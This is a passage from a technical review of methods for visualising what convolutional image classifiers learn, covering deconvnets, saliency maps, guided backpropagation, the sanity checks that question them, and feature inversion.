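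The same method can show how a network's features develop during training. Zeiler and Fergus saved the network after 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64 *epochs* (passes through the training images) and projected the strongest activation of randomly chosen maps each time. The pictures for the lower layers settled within a few epochs, while those for the upper layers took shape only after 40 to 50. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that such networks need to train until they fully converge, which in their case took 70 epochs and about 12 days on one graphics card.

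The researchers explain that some pictures change abruptly from one epoch to the next because a different photograph now activates the feature most strongly. This makes the sequence harder to interpret than it looks, since a slight change in the weights can replace the whole picture when the feature has hardly changed. Projecting the same photographs at every epoch would separate changes in the feature from changes of photograph. The conclusion about late convergence is plausible, but an error curve would support it more directly.

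### Redesigning AlexNet

The most important use of the pictures was to look for faults. AlexNet's first layer had 11-by-11 filters with a stride of 4. When Zeiler and Fergus displayed these filters, they saw very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. Projections from the second layer contained aliasing artefacts, which they attributed to the large stride.

Aliasing happens when samples are too far apart to capture a fine pattern. For example, smooth stripes that repeat every 5 pixels and stripes that repeat every 20 pixels have the same values at every fourth pixel, so a layer that samples only those pixels may fail to distinguish them. Sampling every second pixel gives different values for the two patterns.

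To fix this, the researchers shrank the first-layer filters to 7 by 7 and reduced the stride to 2. After pooling, the first layer then produced maps of 55 by 55 values instead of 27 by 27, about four times as many. The new first-layer filters were more distinctive, fewer of them were "dead", and the artefacts disappeared from the second layer's projections. On the 50,000 validation images, the *top-5 error*, the share of images for which the correct class is not among the network's five best guesses, fell from 18.1% in the researchers' replication of AlexNet to 16.5%, or about 800 fewer errors.

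There is encouraging evidence that the pictures helped, because the researchers saw a specific defect, made a change aimed at it, and then saw the defect go away and the error fall. But part of the diagnosis didn't require a deconvnet, since first-layer filters can be displayed directly. Another repair didn't require one either. The researchers noticed during training that a few first-layer filters dominated the rest, and limited the size of each filter's weights to prevent this.

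They also did not compare the redesign with changes chosen without looking at pictures, but an early version of the preprint and Zeiler's thesis allow a rough comparison. In both, the improved network still has 11-by-11 filters and a stride of 4. Its improvement came from an *ablation study*, in which the researchers removed or resized layers one after another and measured the error. Enlarging layers 3, 4 and 5 from 384, 384 and 256 feature maps to 512, 1,024 and 512 helped. The ECCV version later combined these larger layers with the redesign.

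| Network | First-layer filters | Layers 3 to 5 | Top-5 validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication of AlexNet | 11 × 11, stride 4 | original size | 18.1% |
| Thesis | 11 × 11, stride 4 | enlarged | 16.4% |
| ECCV version | 7 × 7, stride 2 | original size | 16.5% |
| ECCV version | 7 × 7, stride 2 | enlarged | 16.0% |

A change found by systematic trial and error thus reduced the error as much as the one the pictures suggested. This is awkward for a method introduced as an alternative to trial and error. The comparison isn't clean, because the networks differ in other details of training and each figure seems to come from a single run. The redesign also used fewer weights. It makes the first-layer filters smaller, whereas enlarging the middle layers adds about 7.5 million weights to the convolutional layers alone. The table is compatible with the pictures having revealed a real fault,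 but it gives no reason to think they are a better guide than measuring the error of many variants. A fair test would have to count how many variants each approach needed.

Competition results do not settle the matter either. According to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*, Zeiler and Fergus's joint entry had a top-5 error of 13.5%, and an entry from Zeiler's company Clarifai won with 11.7% using only the supplied training data (11.2% with additional data). The descriptions of both entries say that deconvolutional visualisation helped in choosing the architecture. But Andrew Howard reached 13.6% by transforming the images in more ways and combining networks working at different resolutions. All three entries averaged several networks, so the results do not show how much any one design decision contributed.

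### Covering part of the image

The calculation behind a projection might be wrong, so Zeiler and Fergus looked for a check that did not depend on it. They slid a grey square across a photograph. At each position, they ran the classifier and recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable class, and the total activity of the layer-5 map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image.

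In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the classifier switched to "tennis ball". Covering the face also lowered the activity of the strongest feature map in layer 5, whose projection back to pixels showed the dog's face.

In other photographs, the strongest feature map and the classification depended on different parts of the image. For a picture labelled "car wheel", the strongest map responded to lettering on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. For an Afghan hound photographed with people, the strongest map responded to faces, but covering the dog lowered the probability of the correct label the most. The network's decision depends on many maps at once, so a clear picture of one strong feature does not explain it.

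The test's main advantage over the displays is that it changes the image and measures the effect. Positions where covering the image has little effect serve as a comparison for those where the effect is large. The test therefore supports the claim that a feature depends on a particular region of the photograph tested.

The evidence is too weak to support Zeiler and Fergus's further claim that the drop in activity validates their other visualisations. They published three examples in the ECCV version and four in the preprint, and covering a region with a grey square tests only whether the projection is in the right place. A plain crop of the same region from the photograph would also have passed. To check the details of the projection, they would have had to alter the structures it emphasises and leave the rest of the region unchanged. The grey square also adds edges to the image, which may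 cause some of the drop.

The examples show that the classifier responds to the objects themselves and not only to the surrounding scene. They are counterexamples to the idea that networks of this kind use only context, but there are too few photographs to support a broader conclusion.

### The same parts in different dogs

In the preprint, Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether the network treats a dog's left eye in one photograph as the counterpart of the left eye in another. The network's design does not require this. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each.

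If *x*ᵢ is the vector of features in some layer for photograph *i*, and *x̃*ᵢ is the vector after covering the part, the change is εᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *x̃*ᵢ. The researchers kept only the sign of each entry (positive, negative or zero) and calculated the fraction of entries whose signs differed between two photographs. For example, the sign patterns (+, +, 0, 0) and (+, 0, 0, 0) differ in one place out of four, a score of 0.25. A low average over all pairs of photographs means that covering the part has a consistent effect.

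| Covered region | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random region | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, the scores for both eyes are clearly lower than the score for random regions, while the error margins for the nose and the random regions overlap slightly. In layer 7 the differences are negligible, and the researchers suggest this may be because the upper layers have to distinguish between breeds.

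Unlike most of the evidence so far, this experiment has a numerical score and a control. But it used only five dogs, and the control does not rule out a simpler explanation. In photographs of dogs facing the camera, left eyes tend to be in similar places, and each unit in layer 5 still corresponds to a region of the image. Covering the left eyes would then change units at the same positions in every photograph, even if the network did not represent eyes. If the random regions were in different places in each photograph, covering them would not have this effect. A stricter control would have covered the same coordinates in every image, whatever they contained.

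In a larger study the following year, *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014) described the 2013 pictures as "heuristic visualizations" that suggested a rough ability to localise. They tested a network almost identical to AlexNet on photographs of 20 kinds of object in which people had marked points such as a cat's left eye. In one experiment, they used a simple classifier to identify each marked point from the network's features at that location. Its accuracy was 56% with layer 4 features and 20% with layer 1 features. The best result with hand-designed SIFT features was 51%.

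This shows that the features contain information about parts, but Long and colleagues supplied the names of the parts when they trained the classifier. Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether the network matches parts by itself. They warped similar photographs onto a target image by matching features, and transferred the marked points with them. A point counted as correct if it landed within a tenth of the longer side of the object's bounding box. Matching layer-4 features placed 24.9% of the points correctly, compared with 24.7% for matching SIFT features and 19.9% for copying the points without warping.

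That last figure is the score from position alone, and it accounts for most of the learned features' score. The learned features improve on position, but hardly more than SIFT features do. At the strictest tolerance, they scored 4.1% against SIFT's 3.6%. So the suggestion from the five dogs was right, in the modest sense that features learned from class labels can line up parts of different animals about as well as SIFT.

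### Criteria for a good feature

Olshausen and Field had compared their filters with cells in the cortex, and Zeiler and colleagues had compared theirs with Marr's drawings. Zeiler and Fergus judged their features by properties that one would intuitively want, rather than against an outside model of vision. They argued that the features were "far from random, uninterpretable patterns" because higher features combined lower ones, a property called *compositionality*, and because invariance and class discrimination increased from layer to layer. They added a practical criterion, that the pictures should help a designer find and repair faults.

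The evidence for compositionality is the weakest. The displays progress from corners to textures to parts to objects, as one would expect if each layer built its features from those below. But they do not show that the dog feature in layer 5 depends on the dog faces in layer 4. Testing this would require examining the weights between the two, or disabling the layer 4 feature and observing the effect on the layer 5 feature.

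In the preprint, Zeiler and Fergus measured invariance separately by shifting, rotating and rescaling five photographs and recording how far the feature vectors moved. Small changes had a drastic effect on layer 1 and a much weaker one on layer 7, and the classifier's output was stable under shifts and rescaling but not under rotation. The distances in the two layers are on different scales, so the useful comparison is how quickly each rises as the change grows.

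Long and colleagues found similar signs without a backward pass. They replaced each small patch of a photograph with an average of the patches from other photographs whose features were most similar. In a photograph of a cat, eyes and noses of different colours or shapes replaced the originals in the same places, and the fur of various animals replaced the cat's fur. The replacements varied more in higher layers. For comparison, they also chose patches at random from the surrounding region, to show what to expect if the features kept no information about position within their receptive fields.

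Zeiler and Fergus measured class discrimination by training a linear classifier on the features of one layer at a time. Accuracy on Caltech-101 rose from 44.8% with layer 1 to 86.2% with layer 5. On Caltech-256 it rose from 24.6% to 65.6% over the same layers, and then to 71.7% with layer 7. These results are solid evidence about whole layers but provide little evidence about single features, because a linear classifier can combine thousands of units even if none of them makes sense alone. Lee and colleagues' 2009 scores for individual features addressed more directly whether one unit represents one thing.

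These three properties don't make a feature understandable. A unit could be built from simpler ones, ignore shifts and separate dogs from cars very well, and still respond to a pattern that nobody can describe. The practical criterion is whether a picture helps to improve the network. If it leads a designer to a fault and the repair lowers the error, the designer has learned something true about the network, whether or not the picture would satisfy a critic. However, the AlexNet redesign is a single case, and the people who found the fault also invented the method.

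### From preprint to conference paper

Zeiler and Fergus gave the pictures more of the credit for the improved network as the paper moved towards publication. In the abstract of the early preprint, they say that the ablation study enabled them to find better architectures. In the ECCV abstract, they credit the visualisations, "used in a diagnostic role". This follows a change in the experiments, in which 7-by-7 filters replaced the enlarged layers as the main improvement. Their practical claim also became slightly more cautious. In a later version of the preprint, they say that the pictures can help to "debug" problems with the model, and in the ECCV version they say "identify".

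The conference paper also omits the measurements on shifted and rotated images and the experiment with the five dogs. These studies were small, but they were among the few tests of the features that did not depend on someone's impression of a picture. The paper keeps the occlusion test, the accuracy of each layer and the error rates of the redesigned networks. Its claim about performance is also weaker, even though the combined error improved to 14.8%. The early preprint reports that a combination of networks matched the best result on the dataset, while the ECCV version reports that its result is well short of the 2013 winner.

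The ECCV version describes the method's limits in more detail. Zeiler and Fergus explain that a projection is similar to backpropagating a single activation to the pixels, except that it handles rectification differently and omits contrast normalisation. In a footnote, they report that they also tried rectifying according to which units were active in the forward pass, but the pictures were "significantly less clear". Clearer pictures are better for display but not necessarily more accurate. They also acknowledge that each projection shows one activation, not the joint activity of a layer. Layer 5 has 256 maps, so even a faithful picture of the dog face in one map leaves out whatever the other 255 contribute.

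## What the backward pass really shows, from 2013

The deconvnet sends one activation backwards through a classifier to the pixels. Training also uses a backward pass, called *backpropagation*, which computes *gradients*. A gradient measures how fast one number in the network changes when an earlier number changes, and training uses gradients to adjust the weights. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) continued this pass down to the pixels and showed that it differs from the deconvnet in only one step.

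### The gradient as a picture

Let *S*(*I*) be a classifier's score for some class on an image *I*. Near a particular photograph *I*₀, a linear function approximates the score:

*S*(*I*) ≈ *w* · *I* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*S*/∂*I* at *I*₀.

The gradient *w* has one entry per pixel and colour channel. For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues displayed the largest absolute value among the three channels, which gives a *saliency map*. A small change to a bright pixel would alter the score a lot.

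They tested the maps by using them to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition. A colour-segmentation algorithm turned each map into an outline, and the outline into a box. The top-5 error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. But their network was trained without object locations, and it beat their 2012 entry, which was trained with them and had an error of 50.0%. The maps therefore contain information about location, although the segmentation step explains part of the result.

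### Three rules for a ReLU

To compare the gradient with the deconvnet, Simonyan and colleagues followed both through each type of layer.

1. In a convolution, an input value contributes to several outputs, each time multiplied by one weight of the filter. Its gradient is the sum of those outputs' gradients multiplied by the same weights. The deconvnet's transposed filter computes exactly this sum.
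2. In max pooling, a small change to the largest value in a region changes the output by the same amount, and a small change to any other value has no effect. The whole gradient therefore goes to the position of the maximum, which is where the deconvnet's switch points.
3. A ReLU's output changes with its input only if the input is positive. The gradient therefore passes where the *forward* value was positive, but the deconvnet passes a signal where the *backward* signal is positive.

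Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues combined the two conditions in *guided backpropagation* (*Striving for Simplicity*, 2014). The table shows the results of all three rules for four units.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward value before ReLU | 2 | −1 | 3 | −4 |
| Backward signal from above | 1 | 5 | −2 | −3 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
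| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 was off, so it contributed nothing to the activation under study, but the deconvnet still passes on its signal of 5, the largest in the row. Unit 3 was on and lowered the activation, and only the gradient keeps this negative influence.

In the five-pixel example from the previous section, the second-layer unit computes *x*₂ − 2*x*₃ + *x*₄ near the image (0, 3, 1, 0, 2), so its gradient is (0, 1, −2, 1, 0). Raising the third pixel by 0.1 lowers the activation by 0.2, as the gradient predicts. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation both give (0, 1, −1, 0, 0). Changing the fourth pixel also changes the activation, but both methods give it a value of 0, so neither measures the effect of changing a pixel.

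### Networks without pooling

Springenberg and colleagues needed a new rule because their networks shrink the feature maps with stride-2 convolutions instead of max pooling. One such network, with 12 convolutional layers and about a sixth as many weights as AlexNet, had a top-1 error of 41.2% on ImageNet, close to AlexNet's 40.7%.

Such a network has no switches, and the deconvnet ignores which units were on in the forward pass. The photograph can therefore affect the deconvnet's picture only through the size of the chosen activation, so any two photographs that activate a unit give the same picture, differing at most in brightness. Springenberg and colleagues saw this as an opportunity, because the picture would then describe the feature rather than the photograph.

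Without switches, the deconvnet worked for the first three layers, where the pictures showed simple patterns, but it produced no sharp, recognisable structure in higher layers. The researchers' explanation was that higher units are more invariant, so no single image represents what activates them, and a method has to use a particular photograph to get a reasonable picture. Guided backpropagation gets this information from the record of which ReLUs were on instead of from the switches.

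For a direct comparison, they replaced the trained network's strides with 2-by-2 max pooling so that they could compute switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with or without the switches, but the deconvnet "fails completely" without them. The test was a little unfair to the deconvnet because the network had not been trained with pooling. They also tried a network that had, and guided backpropagation still gave cleaner pictures. They judged all the results by eye, and each published comparison uses four photographs.

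### The same picture for different classes

Researchers soon began to judge methods, and even networks, by how clean their pictures were. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, praised guided backpropagation for producing the sharpest pictures of the features important for classification. They applied it to two photographs in four networks, with error rates from 41.8% to 23.4%, and observed that the more accurate networks had more sharply focused features. The comparison assumes that sharper pictures represent a network's features more accurately.

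A simple test of that assumption is to keep the same photograph and choose a different unit. If a picture explains why one unit responded, the picture for another unit should usually look different. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), *Salient Deconvolutional Networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) showed that some backward-pass methods lack "neuron discriminativity", meaning that the picture depends very little on the unit, or neuron, it is supposed to explain.

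Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, confirmed the problem for class scores. They used VGG-16, a classifier with 16 layers of weights, and 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they picked two classes at random, made a picture for each class and measured the distance between the two pictures. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation, whose pictures hardly changed between classes.

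They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a fur hat. The gradient changed considerably, but the other two pictures stayed almost the same even though the network's answer had changed.

The distances between the pictures for two classes are stronger evidence against the deconvnet and guided backpropagation than for the gradient. In an untrained VGG-16, where the class scores are meaningless, the gradient pictures for two classes were also much further apart than the other methods' pictures. Two patterns of noise are far apart too, so a large distance doesn't show that either picture explains its class.

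### Why an untrained network returns the photograph

Nie and colleagues had an explanation for the clean pictures, and it doesn't involve anything the network has learned. Take a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final layer that adds up the responses into class scores. If *y*ⱼ is the image patch at position *j*, *w*ᵢ is filter *i*, and *v*ᵢⱼ is the weight connecting that filter at that position to the chosen class, the score is

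*S* = Σᵢⱼ *v*ᵢⱼ max(*w*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ, 0).

All the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *c*. The argument for guided backpropagation then has four steps.

1. Filter *i* at position *j* receives the backward signal *v*ᵢⱼ. Guided backpropagation keeps it only if *v*ᵢⱼ is positive and the filter was active, so that *w*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ > 0. At position *j* it draws the sum of the surviving filters, each multiplied by its *v*ᵢⱼ.
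2. The class weights are independent of the filters. With many filters, the sum is therefore close to the number of filters times the product of two averages. One is the average of max(*v*, 0), which is *c*/√(2π). The other is the average of *w* with every inactive filter counted as zero.
3. Each filter is the sum of a part that points along the patch and a part at right angles to it. Only the first part decides whether the filter is active. Among active filters, the parts at right angles point equally often in opposite directions and cancel. The parts along the patch all point the same way, and they average to (*c*/√(2π)) *y*ⱼ/‖*y*ⱼ‖.
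4. The backward pass therefore draws at each position a copy of the patch that was there, adjusted to a standard contrast. The overlapping copies add up to approximately the whole photograph, for every class.

An example with eight units shows the cancellation. The patch is (1, 0) and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter occurs twice, once with a backward signal of 1 and once with −1. Guided backpropagation keeps only the active filters with a positive signal, (1, 1) and (1, −1), which add up to (2, 0), twice the patch. The gradient keeps both signals for each active filter, so they cancel to (0, 0). The deconvnet keeps every filter with a positive signal, active or not, so the four filters also add up to (0, 0). In a random network the cancellation is imperfect, so the gradient and the deconvnet produce noise.

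The deconvnet works with max pooling because the switches record where the largest value in each region came from. That is usually a place where the filter responded positively, so the switches provide most of the selection that the forward ReLU states provide in guided backpropagation. This would explain why Springenberg and colleagues' deconvnet failed without switches.

The experiments agreed with the theory. With 256 random filters of 7 by 7 pixels and a photograph of a tabby cat, only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable picture. After Nie and colleagues added max pooling, the deconvnet did too. Filter size also matters, because a small patch takes far fewer filters to recover than a large one. In a fully connected network, where every unit is connected to the whole image, all three methods gave noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, the results did not match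 those from a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

In an untrained VGG-16, both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation reproduced the cat in the input photograph in fine detail. Zeiler and Fergus's work lacked a control that combined good switches with the wrong activations. This test comes close to one, because the switches came from the photograph but the filters detected nothing in particular.

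For trained networks the theory is less complete. Trained filters match only some kinds of patch, so patches unlike any filter, such as those without edges, are missing from the backward picture. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery. They argue that the result is the same for every class because all units in the first fully connected layer have nearly the same backward picture. Their evidence is that histograms of two units' weights look alike, which is weak support because two units can have the same weights in a different order.

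Their experiments support the conclusion better. They loaded VGG-16 with trained weights up to the last group of convolutional layers and left the rest random. The guided-backpropagation picture was almost the same as in the fully trained network. When they instead randomised only the first convolutional layer, the picture became blurry. It depends on what the convolutional layers have learned but hardly at all on the layers that turn the learned features into a class.

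### A linear model with a known answer

With photographs, nobody knows what the correct picture would be. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, therefore used a model so simple that they did know. An image has two pixels,

*x* = *y* (1, 0) + ε (1, 1).

The *signal* *y* is the quantity the model should detect, and it affects only the first pixel. The *distractor* ε affects both pixels equally, like a change in the lighting. The filter *w* = (1, −1) recovers *y* exactly by subtracting the second pixel from the first. If *y* is 0.5 and ε is 2, the image is (2.5, 2) and the output is 0.5. The signal contributes (0.5, 0) to the image.

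The model has no ReLU, so the gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation all return the filter, (1, −1). The second pixel contains none of the signal, and the model uses it only to cancel the distractor. A viewer who saw the filter would wrongly conclude that the model detects a bright pixel next to a dark one. The filter changes with the distractor even when the signal stays in the first pixel. If the distractor were (1, −1), the right filter would be (1, 1), and if it were (1, 2), the filter would be (1, −0.5).

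Zeiler and Fergus wanted to show the input pattern that caused an activation, but their method shows the wrong pattern for the simplest possible network. The gradient does correctly show how the output responds to each pixel. Kindermans and colleagues accept this and treat "function" and "signal" as separate things to visualise. The two coincide when the only noise in the image is unstructured, because no filter can cancel such noise and the best filter points along the signal.

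The same caution applies to displayed first-layer filters, which show how a unit computes its response and may include weights that only cancel part of the input. But a basis function in sparse coding shows what its coefficient adds to an image, so it corresponds to the signal direction (1, 0).

Whether real networks contain such distractors is an empirical matter. Kindermans and colleagues report that in VGG-16, a direction estimated from data captures more of the information in a neuron's input than its weight vector does. Their alternative method, PatternNet, uses these directions in the backward pass. For a neuron with inputs *h*, the direction is

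*a* = cov[*h*]*w* / (*w*ᵀ cov[*h*] *w*),

where cov[*h*] is the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the two-pixel model this gives (1, 0), as it should, provided that *y* and ε are uncorrelated.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that needs no correct answer. If a picture explains what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the picture. They took Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, and replaced its weights with random ones in 17 stages, from the output down to the first layer. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They compared the pictures from before and after using rank correlations and SSIM, an index of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images.

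The gradient changed, and so did Grad-CAM, a coarse heat map computed from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation did not change at any stage, even when the whole network was random. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output to that of an edge detector, which highlights a bird's outline convincingly without any training.

The test also showed how unreliable visual judgement is. Two other methods multiply the gradient, or an average of gradients, by the image itself, so a person could still make out the bird in their pictures after several stages of randomisation. Yet the rank correlation between the signed values had dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

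In a further experiment, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them with over 95% accuracy. A network trained this way cannot learn what makes a digit a "0" or a "7". Its guided-backpropagation picture of a handwritten 0 differed from that of a properly trained network, but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Someone who saw only that picture would probably have accepted it as an explanation.

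One of these results was partly wrong. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a bug in the guided backpropagation code that had kept the pictures identical when the early layers were randomised. In their test on VGG-16, the picture stayed the same when they randomised the last layer. The corrected finding is that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the later layers, not to the entire network. This fits Nie and colleagues' results on partly trained networks much better than the original claim did.

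### Rules that lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in a wider family of methods. Many of these pass back a positive quantity called *relevance* instead of a gradient. Relevance starts at the class score and is divided among the units of each lower layer. The most common rule, the *z*⁺ rule, divides a unit's relevance in proportion to the positive contributions the unit received and ignores the negative ones.

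Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose each layer has two units, where the first passes two-thirds of its relevance to the first unit below and one-third to the second, and the second does the reverse. Two explanations start as far apart as possible, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67), and after three they are (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52). The cosine of the angle between them starts at 0 and rises to 0.80, 0.98 and 0.997 after one, two and three layers. The picture that reaches the input is therefore nearly the same for every class. Sixt and colleagues proved that products of such matrices converge in this way under mild conditions.

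The proof does not cover guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, because rectifying the backward signal makes the pass nonlinear. For these methods, Sixt and colleagues relied on Nie and colleagues' theory and on measurements. For each of 200 photographs, they sent five random signals down from the top of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and measured how closely pairs of signals aligned. For nearly all the modified methods, the cosine reached at least 0.99. PatternNet was among them, so although it gives the right answer in the linear model, it loses information from the later layers of a deep one. Of the modified rules, only DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions affect each other, avoided the problem.

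According to Sixt and colleagues, the failure went unnoticed partly because most ImageNet photographs contain one kind of object. A method that highlights the only animal in the picture will seem to explain "dog" even if it ignores the class.

### Where the verdict on class explanations stands

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) is the best reply to the randomisation tests. It argues that their results depend on the data. If an image contains one object on an empty background, a trained and a random network may both highlight it, because there is nothing else to highlight. The study therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered for the task, and their maps looked different from those of a random network.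 This evidence gave no reason to prefer one method over the other.

The two sets of results are probably compatible. Guided backpropagation depends on a network's convolutional layers, and the digit network and the shape network had different ones. A network that never needs to recognise shapes can stop detecting them early on. This difference between networks is little evidence about whether the method could separate two classes within one network, where the convolutional layers are the same for both. Nie and colleagues found almost no difference in that comparison.

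Other later work mostly supports the criticism. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight-randomisation test and again found that methods that leave the gradient unmodified are sensitive to it. A textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), describes guided backpropagation as essentially an edge detector. This is slightly overstated, because Nie and colleagues compared the method with a real edge detector and found that guided backpropagation also removes some of the background. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026), a taxonomy of methods that assign importance to inputs, still used guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails sanity checks because of a modified backward rule.

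Passing the checks is also only weak evidence that a method works. Another test deletes the pixels that a method ranks as most important and retrains the network, on the assumption that losing important pixels should hurt accuracy most. Sixt and colleagues note that guided backpropagation did as badly on this test as integrated gradients, which averages unmodified gradients, and that both did worse than a random ranking.

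*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a more charitable reading, proposing that the modified methods show the input information the network uses rather than how much each pixel contributed. That would explain their reported successes in revealing networks that rely on accidental cues, but it also means giving up the claim that a bright pixel is an important one. People still make that claim. For instance, *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses a variant of guided backpropagation to show which pixels provide evidence for a network's output.

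### Pictures of single features

Most of these tests concern class scores, but Zeiler and Fergus designed the deconvnet for features in the middle of a network. A picture of a unit in layer 3 cannot depend on the weights of layers 4 to 8, because the backward pass starts below them. Randomising those layers therefore doesn't test the picture, though it is a fair test of an explanation of a "dog" score.

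The image-recovery argument does apply to a second-layer unit, where the weights *v* in the derivation are the unit's own weights on the first layer's feature maps. Even if these weights were random, guided backpropagation would produce a rough copy of whatever patch lay in the unit's receptive field. So a projection's resemblance to its photograph is not, by itself, evidence that the unit detects what the photograph shows.

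The pictures reliably show only limited information. A unit's picture cannot extend beyond its receptive field. In guided backpropagation, every non-blank pixel connects to the unit through other units that were active on this photograph and received a positive signal from the layer above. The gradient is exact for very small changes, which anyone can check by changing a pixel slightly and running the network again.

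Differences between projections from the same photograph are more informative than any single projection. Trained convolutional layers filter out some patches for every class, and grass, with its many edges, may survive this filtering better than smooth surfaces do. The nine projections of the grass map in layer 5 may therefore be weaker evidence about that map than they seem. Projecting other layer-5 maps from the same positions in the same nine photographs would settle this. If grass appeared in those projections too, it would reflect the filtering in the lower layers. Zeiler and Fergus's display doesn't allow this comparison, because it shows each map only on the photographs that activate it most.

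## Reconstructing images from features and synthesising preferred images, from 2014

A deconvnet's picture can resemble the photograph just because it reuses the photograph's switches. *Feature inversion* avoids this by using only the activations of a single layer. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) start from random noise and search for an image that produces the same activations as the photograph. If very different images produce those activations, the layer has lost the information that distinguishes them.

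### Searching for an image with the same features

Let Φ(*x*) be the activations that an image *x* produces at the chosen layer, and Φ₀ the activations that the photograph produced. Leaving out a scaling constant, Mahendran and Vedaldi minimise

‖Φ(*x*) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁*R*₁(*x*) + λ₂*R*₂(*x*).

The first term is zero when the activations match. The other two are *image priors*, which favour natural-looking images regardless of the photograph. *R*₁ adds up the sixth powers of pixel values, which discourages extreme values. *R*₂ adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smoothness. A milder penalty on these differences, called total variation, left isolated spikes in the pictures. Squaring the differences removed the spikes but softened the edges.

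Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 photographs from their activations at every layer of a close copy of AlexNet, which had not trained on those photographs. The mismatch in the table is the distance between the activations of a photograph and those of its reconstruction, as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two test photographs.

| Layer | Activations | Mismatch | Reconstruction |
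|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 290,400 | 10.0% | Almost the original image |
| Convolution 4 | 64,896 | 13.3% | Faithful but fuzzier |
| Pooling 5 | 9,216 | 19.0% | Still recognisable as the same picture |
| Fully connected 7, after ReLU | 4,096 | 15.5% | Similar parts, differently arranged |
| Fully connected 8 (class scores) | 1,000 | 8.5% | Some parts, often repeated |

Reconstructions from the last layer have the smallest mismatch but look least like the original images. The mismatch is measured between activations rather than pixels, and many very different images can produce nearly the same 1,000 scores. For example, from the scores for a photograph of a flamingo, the search produced several flamingos or parts of them, at various positions and sizes. These reconstructions are not photographs, so they don't establish that many real photographs share nearly the same scores.

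Inverting only the central 5 by 5 positions of a layer sometimes reconstructed a much smaller area of the image than the units' receptive fields cover. Inverting each of the two separate groups of channels in AlexNet's early layers showed that one preserved mainly coarse colour and the other mainly fine differences in brightness.

The pictures depend on both the layer and the strength of the priors. When Mahendran and Vedaldi made the smoothness penalty a hundred times weaker, the mismatch at the last layer fell to 5.3%, but the result barely resembled a natural image. They chose the strength partly by eye, making the penalty ten times stronger in the middle layers than in the early ones, and ten times stronger again in the late layers. Some of the increase in fuzziness with depth may therefore come from the penalty. Using a single setting would make the layers easier to compare.

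There is a reasonable argument for judging reconstructions partly by how natural they look. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that training on photographs leaves a network's behaviour on other images essentially unspecified. An image that matches the activations but looks like noise is of little use to someone who wants to know how the network processes photographs. But a prior strong enough to exclude such images also affects the images it allows.

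### Predicting the average image

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, train a second network to predict the photograph from its features. Once trained, it takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with about 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. Training minimises the average squared pixel error

E‖*x* − *f*(φ)‖²,

where φ is the feature vector of photograph *x* and *f*(φ) is the prediction.

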